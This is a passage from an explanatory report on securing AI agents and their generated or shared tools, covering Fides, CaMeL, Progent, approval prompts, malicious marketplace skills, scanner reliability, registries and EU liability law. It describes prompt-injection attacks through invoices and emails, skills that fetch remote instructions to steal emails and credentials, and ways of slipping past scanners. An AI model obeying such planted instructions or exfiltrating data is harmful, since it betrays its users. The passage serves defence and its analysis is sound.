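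### Labels on data: Fides and CaMeL

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system from Microsoft called Fides that does this with two labels on every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. The integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result:

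**readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)**

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is labelled untrusted if either piece is. A policy engine outside the model checks the labels before any consequential action, such as sending an email. It would block the attack through check_vat_number because the invoice's label does not list the public website as a permitted reader.

The untrusted label soon spreads to everything the agent does, and the policy engine would have to block most consequential actions. Fides therefore stores untrusted data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If it needs a fact from the data, a second model without any tools reads the variable and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The firm could use the same method to release a VAT number while keeping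 the rest of the invoice confidential.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails and other data that an agent reads. Fides stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies. Without the policy checks, some attacks succeeded against every design tested, including Fides. This is direct evidence for enforcing limits outside the model. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced task success by 6.3%. Both models are old, so the size of this reduction may differ today.

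CaMeL, which Wang and colleagues class with Fides as an information-flow defence, separates planning from reading untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. The software that runs the program tracks the origin of each value. Text in an invoice, for example, cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before any model reads the invoice. The design is less suitable for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on the data.

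Stored tools fit this approach well. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. An agent that reads invoices itself must look at each page to decide what to type. With parse_invoice, it can make the same two calls for every invoice, one to extract the rows and one to add them to the ledger, without seeing the page or the rows. Hidden text on the invoice then never reaches a model that can act on it. For agents that write code, Anthropic similarly suggests that the harness can replace personal data with placeholders before the model sees them, and restore the real values when another tool needs them.

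Generated tools also weaken Fides's assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy. If an agent read a malicious page before it wrote parse_invoice, the description might contain an instruction from that page, and every later agent would read it. A person should therefore review the description as well as the code. Someone also has to choose the labels for the tool's output. The safe default is to combine the labels of everything the tool read, including data stored inside it.

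### Rules for each task: Progent

Labels control where data can go. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts which calls an agent can make during a particular task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error explaining why, so the agent can try something else.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice requests. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a chat service, so a model proposes rules that would let the agent read emails and post. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent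 blocks the call.

The attacker might also persuade the model to propose a rule that allows the attack. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that compares the old and new rules logically. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically, but somebody must approve any change that adds them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to loosen its rules. Because of the solver's check, this can't happen without somebody's approval, unless an operator sets Progent to approve every addition automatically.

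On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another security benchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. The results depend on the quality of the rules. Progent also does not address attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. For example, a malicious invoice could still cause the agent to report a false total without making a forbidden call.

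A rule could let the Dutch supplier's agent call parse_invoice only on files in that supplier's folder. But if Progent checks only the agent's calls, it cannot detect whether the function also opens other files. To control that access, the firm needs either the sandbox or rules that also apply to the calls the generated code itself makes.

### What a person should approve

When an agent asks a person to approve every risky action, the person stops reading the requests. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send a user so many login prompts that the user eventually accepts one. Once people click "allow" out of habit, their approval is weak evidence of what they meant to authorise. Progent's division helps, since only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. For the monthly invoice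 run, the bookkeeper could approve reading one folder, calling parse_invoice and adding rows to the ledger, and the harness would ask only about other actions.

The requests that remain should show what would change and give enough detail for a decision:

```
New permission requested for parse_invoice
now:         reads one invoice, no network
requested:   send page images to an outside text-recognition service
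data sent:   supplier's name, prices and bank details
reason:      two scanned invoices contain no readable text (agent's account)
came after:  the agent read invoice 1187.pdf, an untrusted file
duration:    this run only
if refused:  the bookkeeper types in the two invoices
```

The harness should fill in every line it can from its own records and label the reason as coming from the agent, because a manipulated agent can give a convincing reason for a harmful request. The line about 1187.pdf shows the bookkeeper that the idea may have come from the invoice. She should never have to enter a password in such a request. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user for more information, and NIST notes that an agent could use this to collect credentials. MCP's documentation does warn against using it for sensitive information.

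Approval also has to cover later changes, some of which leave the code untouched:

| Change | New approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Yes | The old approval covers a different hash |
| A new description | Yes | Agents use it to decide when and how to call the tool |
| A wider manifest | Yes | The same code can reach more |
| A narrower manifest | No | It only removes access, though the tests must still pass |
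| A new group of callers | Yes | The tool may now handle more sensitive data |
| A new tool that can send data out | Yes, for the new tool | It could pass on what other tools return |
| More invoices from a known supplier | No | The original approval covers them |

The approver must also have the authority to grant the access. The bookkeeper can let parse_invoice read another supplier's invoices, but an agent's request to use it on payslips should go to whoever is responsible for payroll.

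## Shared tools: malicious code, inherited faults and responsibility

In July the firm's accountant sees how much typing parse_invoice saves and asks for a copy. The bookkeeper emails version a41c…, and the accountant passes it on to forty other clients. The bookkeeper knows that the agent built the function around a few dozen suppliers, that "total" means the amount due, and that unusual documents need to be checked. The clients have only the name, a one-line description and whatever the accountant remembers to tell them.

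A fault in a shared tool also reaches many ledgers at once. Version a41c… reads every date with the day first. Suppose that each of the forty clients receives one invoice a month from an American supplier. On 132 of the 365 days in a year, the day is no higher than 12 and differs from the number of the month, so the function swaps the two without raising an error. About 36% of the American invoices therefore get a wrong date that looks normal, which makes about 14 wrong rows a month across all the clients. If each client's agent had written its own function, only some would have made this mistake, and the accountant might have noticed the difference. When the firm corrects parse_invoice in September, that one fix could repair all forty ledgers, but only if somebody sends it to the clients.

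The clients may also find tools on the internet, written by people they know nothing about.

### Private libraries, company registries and public marketplaces

| Collection | Who can add a tool | What a user can find out | How a warning reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private library | One firm's staff and agents | Almost everything, by asking the bookkeeper | She changes a version pin |
| Organisation's registry | Employees, often after a review | The author, the author's team and usually the purpose | Through the company's own systems |
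| Public marketplace | Almost anyone | The files, the description and figures such as downloads | Often only if users go looking |

Companies run their registries in different ways. In *Agent Skills*, Jones describes an internal marketplace at the payments company Block, where engineers share hundreds of skills and use them with several different agents. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees submit skills through an ordinary office application, and a person reviews each one before it reaches the agents. BetterFutureLabs updates its shared code-review skill when a reviewer catches a recurring problem that the skill missed. In each case, whoever finds a fault can talk to the people who maintain the skill.

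Public marketplaces are too large for people to review every skill. Jones reports that skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, listed a million skills in seven months, or about 4,700 a day. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing them all would take almost 100 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. Jones also reports nearly 280 million installations, a count of downloads rather than users.

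### Faults that agents create or import

An agent can put a dangerous fault into a tool without an attacker's help. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a different type of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second was similar but might involve a dangerous input, such as an archive built to write a file outside that folder. A model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

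Eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In 34.5% of cases the stored tool itself was vulnerable. In another 31% the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. An admission test could catch the vulnerable tools but could not prevent the careless uses, which happened later.

These rates are rough. Each case counts for four percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that scored best, was also the judge, and all eight models are now old. The main results also do not include agents that wrote new code for the second task, so they do not show how much of the danger comes from reuse.

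Another of the paper's examples shows how a tool can become unsafe when it is reused in a new setting. An agent wrote a tool to find personal details in customer data, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The VAT table in parse_invoice has the same weakness, because it covers only the countries of the original firm's suppliers.

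Agents are also poor at rejecting other people's malicious code. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate was 7.28%, and two models refused only 0.27% of the samples. Adding a one-sentence instruction to assess a project's safety before converting it raised the refusal rate to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still failed to refuse about three samples in ten, and the main results do not show how many harmless projects they would have refused under the same instruction.

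Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before it enters the library and having a second model check it again whenever an agent reuses it in a new setting. They did not test this. The second check addresses the right problem, though models acting as judges tend to approve too much.

### Malicious skills in public collections

In June 2026 the security company AIR published a demonstration of how a stranger's skill can spread. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill, supposedly for building web pages with a Google design tool, and submitted it to a collection on GitHub. The collection had about 36,000 stars (users' marks of approval), and its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

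Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, because its files were harmless. The files directed the agent to a web page for further instructions, and AIR changed that page after the checks. The new page only made the agent send AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used the same access to take files.

AIR reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed this number, and AIR had a commercial reason to publish a large one because it was launching its own managed marketplace at the time. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by September AIR had $50 million in funding and a product that checks skills. The evidence for the method is better. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, its review and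 the skill's file in GitHub's public records. Another security company, Trail of Bits, had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a campaign by real attackers that Zenity presented at the Black Hat security conference. The attackers copied genuine skills on skills.sh under nearly identical names and kept the copies harmless while their download counts grew. Later they added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys. One family of copies had more than 1.7 million installs, but Zenity stresses that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Zenity is a vendor, and it launched a free service for testing skills in the same announcement.

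Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still have to delete the copies they installed.

Several companies have tried to count malicious skills. JFrog, which sells software for storing and scanning programs, first did so in its 2026 report and found 969 with high-impact payloads, according to the press release carried by CIO Influence. Without a rate, this count does not show how likely a user is to encounter one. Three other audits give a total as well. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) covers an audit of the marketplace ClawHub by the security company Koi. *Technical Report* (2026), by the security company Snyk, examined skills from several marketplaces. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding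 In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports the largest count, by the antivirus company ESET.

| Auditor | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 payloads | Up to 1.9% |
| ESET | About 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |

The shares differ by a factor of about 36. The auditors looked at different collections and may have defined "malicious" differently. A single group can also change the result. Koi linked 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appeared to be one campaign, and without them the share would have been 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. A rate from one marketplace in one month is therefore a poor guide to the risk of installing a skill from another.

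A skill can also become dangerous even if its author meant no harm. Authors often put made-up web addresses in examples, but some of those addresses belong to someone. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub, and that the addresses sent some visitors to scams. An agent that learns from those files could copy the addresses into new tools.

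### What a scanner's verdict means

Most scanners search a skill's files for signs of harmful behaviour. Their verdicts are less certain than a red or green label suggests. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* defines "malicious" as a finding with high-confidence proof, and "suspicious" as behaviour that could be harmful or harmless depending on facts the scanner lacks. For example, an instruction to install an unverified skill from GitHub would count as suspicious, although many harmless skills contain one.

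Two cases show why scanners raise false alarms. ClawHub's *Brand Frontend* (2026) is the scan result for a skill that designs web pages. The scanner rated the skill suspicious but also concluded that it "appears to be what it says". The instructions expected an access key that the registry entry did not mention, which is worth fixing but is not evidence of an attack. *AI Agent Skills*, by the security company Safety, describes a collection that set off many alarms. The collection was in effect a reference library on attack techniques, full of the commands that scanners search for.

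Scanners also give conflicting results. The Hacker News cites research that attributes this to scanners checking each skill in isolation, without following its external links or tracking later changes.

To interpret a verdict, a user needs to know what share of malicious skills the scanner catches (s) and what share of harmless ones it flags (f). The vendors' headline counts give neither. AIR's demonstration proves that scanners can miss an attack, but one skill cannot show how often they do. Even good rates would leave a problem, because malicious skills are rare. If a share p of all skills is malicious, the chance that a flagged skill really is malicious is:

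**ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

At ESET's share of 1 in 300, 100 of every 30,000 skills would be malicious. A scanner that caught 90% of malicious skills and flagged 2% of harmless ones would find 90 of those 100 and raise 598 false alarms. Only 13% of its alarms would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

In this example, only about 1 in 2,900 of the skills that pass would be malicious, but this assumes that attackers submit each skill only once. Trail of Bits concluded that attackers can keep altering a skill until it passes. A catch rate measured on old attacks will therefore overstate the protection against new ones.

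Zenity's service runs a skill and observes what it does, which can expose behaviour that the files conceal. The result applies only to that run, so it is out of date if a web page that the skill reads changes the following week. Security scanners of either type are also unlikely to flag version a41c… of parse_invoice, because it reads an invoice and returns rows, as its description says. They don't check whether a date should be 7 February or 2 July.

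### How a registry could handle a faulty tool

Suppose the accountant sets up a small registry for the forty clients. An entry could look like this in September:

```
tool:          parse_invoice, version a41c…
owner:         the firm that made it; contact: the bookkeeper
tested on:     printed invoices from European suppliers
status:        quarantined on 14 September
fault:         swaps day and month on some American invoices
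check:         rows from suppliers that write the month first,
               where the day on the invoice is 12 or lower
replacement:   the corrected version, after a test on your own suppliers
installed by:  40 clients, with an address for each
```

**Admission** checks should apply to every version of a tool. The attackers' skills in Zenity's case would have passed an honest check on the first day, because they were harmless then. The registry should rerun the tests itself instead of accepting the author's results, compare the tool's name with existing ones to catch imitations, and review the tool more closely if it contains any instruction to fetch more instructions from outside. A valid signature helps establish who sent the file, but not whether it is safe. Download counts should restart at zero with each version, so that a changed tool cannot benefit from the old one's reputation.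 Stars for a whole collection, which made AIR's skill look popular, should not appear beside a single skill.

An **owner** is a person or organisation that answers reports and can issue a correction. If a tool changes owner, the registry should review the next version as it would any submission from a stranger. If an owner stops responding, the registry could keep the tool available to existing users with a warning, but should not offer it to new ones.

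Users need a private channel for **reporting** security problems, since attackers can learn what to try from a public report. Ordinary faults such as the date error can go in a public list. A useful report contains the version's hash, the input and the wrong result, with customers' data removed.

**Quarantine** stops new installations while somebody investigates. It is reversible, so a registry can act on weaker evidence than it would need for permanent withdrawal. If one credible user reports that a tool is stealing passwords, a few hours of unnecessary quarantine would do much less harm than a few hours of theft. The case for quarantine is less clear with the date error, because blocking parse_invoice on the last day of the month would leave forty clients typing invoices by hand, even though the tool still works for every supplier except the American ones. Competitors could also file false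 reports, so a person should review each quarantine within a day or two.

**Notice** is the part that public marketplaces handle worst. Removing a skill from the website doesn't remove the copies on users' machines, as the Zenity case showed. The accountant can write to forty clients, but a marketplace may not know who its users are, and many of them would prefer to stay anonymous. Their harnesses could instead download a list of hashes of withdrawn skills each day and block any skill on it, so the marketplace wouldn't need a list of users. A notice must also explain how to find the damage already done.

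### The Agent Skills standard moves to a foundation

The SKILL.md standard is the obvious candidate to supply a common format for such notices. In October 2026, Anthropic transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with Block and OpenAI in 2025 (*Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation*, 22 October 2026). The transfer covers the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals. More than 70 agent platforms support it.

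The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) confirmed the transfer on the same day and took on three other projects. One of them, Alibaba's OpenSandbox, is meant for running agents safely. It is separate from the skill format, so a skill's validity doesn't guarantee that it will be run in a sandbox.

The transfer changed who decides about the format, but not the format itself. According to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), the specification had no version number at the time, which made it hard to state exactly which rules a registry enforced. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap that includes versioned releases, a formal process for changes and security guidance for people who write or install skills.

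The standard does not cover most of a registry's work. It does not require a skill to have an owner, a content hash, an enforceable permission manifest or a way to announce a withdrawal. An author can put extra facts in a general-purpose metadata field, as Willison (2025) notes in *Agent Skills*. The accountant could use that field for the bookkeeper's address, but no agent would have to read it. This may have been a sensible choice for a small format that anyone can adopt in an afternoon, but it means that two registries can accept the same skill and give users very different protection.

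### Who should answer for a wrong ledger row

In October a bakery, one of the accountant's forty clients, learns that it reported a July purchase in the wrong tax period and must pay a €600 penalty. Five parties had some influence on the row for that purchase.

| Party | What it controlled | When it should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model writes code, and the claims made for it | If it concealed a known weakness or promised a reliability that the model lacks |
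| Operator, the firm whose agent wrote the tool | The sample invoices, the tests, the description and the decision to share | If it offered the tool for any supplier after testing only European invoices |
| Approver, the bookkeeper | The checks that the firm gave her to do | If she skipped them, though the firm should normally answer to outsiders for her work |
| Registry, here the accountant | What the clients received, and when they heard of faults | If it knew of the fault and left the clients uninformed |
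| Later user, the bakery | Which invoices it processed, and whether anyone checked the rows | If it ignored a stated limit or a warning |

Responsibility depends on who knew about the fault, and when. If the firm corrected its own copy in September and forgot to tell the accountant, the firm bears most of the responsibility, because it alone had the information that would have prevented further errors. If it did tell the accountant, who passed nothing on, the accountant should pay for any mistake that a prompt warning would have prevented. If the bakery received the warning and filed the return anyway, it has little cause for complaint. Records of versions and notices would let the parties establish which of these happened.

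The model developer bears little of the responsibility in all three versions. It did not choose the sample invoices or decide that a function for one firm should serve forty others. A good model might have asked whether any supplier was American, but the developer cannot see each customer's suppliers, and the bookkeeper could have answered the question in a minute. The developer's share of responsibility would grow if the same mistake appeared in thousands of customers' tools and the developer had done nothing about the reports.

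It would be fair to blame the approver only for what she was able to judge, though firms may be tempted to blame her for more because her name is on the approval. The bookkeeper can tell whether a row matches an invoice, but she cannot read Python, so her approval of code does not mean the code has been checked. The firm should either give her cases that make the code's assumptions visible or have somebody else review those assumptions.

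### What EU law covers

Two EU laws adopted in 2024 apply to software in general. Neither has rules specifically for tools that agents write, so how they apply to parse_invoice is partly guesswork.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices supplied on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties, such as secure design and security updates, begin on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. If the accountant offered parse_invoice under the office's name as part of a paid service, the office could be the manufacturer, even though a model wrote the code. If the original firm had kept the function to itself,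 it would have supplied nothing to the market.

The Act deals with cybersecurity, so it would apply to a flaw that lets an attacker read invoices but probably not to a wrong date. Under its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as supplying it. It is less clear whether a marketplace supplies the skills it promotes or charges for. The Act also defines software as computer code, so a skill that contains only prose may not qualify, even if an agent follows the prose and deletes a folder.

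The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, explicitly including software, without proof of negligence. It applies through each member state's legislation to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed and supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive would not help the bakery. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses such as a tax penalty. The bakery would have to rely on its contract with the accountant or on national negligence law. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

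The directive matters more for tools that affect the physical world. If a generated tool gave a false reading and a machine injured a worker as a result, the worker could claim against the machine's manufacturer, and possibly against whoever supplied the tool as a component. Courts would have to decide whether the tool counts as a product, because the recitals exclude information and "mere source code" from the definition, and a Python tool is usually distributed and run as source code. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can also become liable as its manufacturer, but nobody has established who that is when an agent rewrites its own tool after installation, using a model from one company and settings from another.

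For a loss like the bakery's, a page in the accountant's contract would help more than either law. It could specify who must pass on warnings and by when, as well as who corrects the ledgers and who pays a penalty if the warning comes late.
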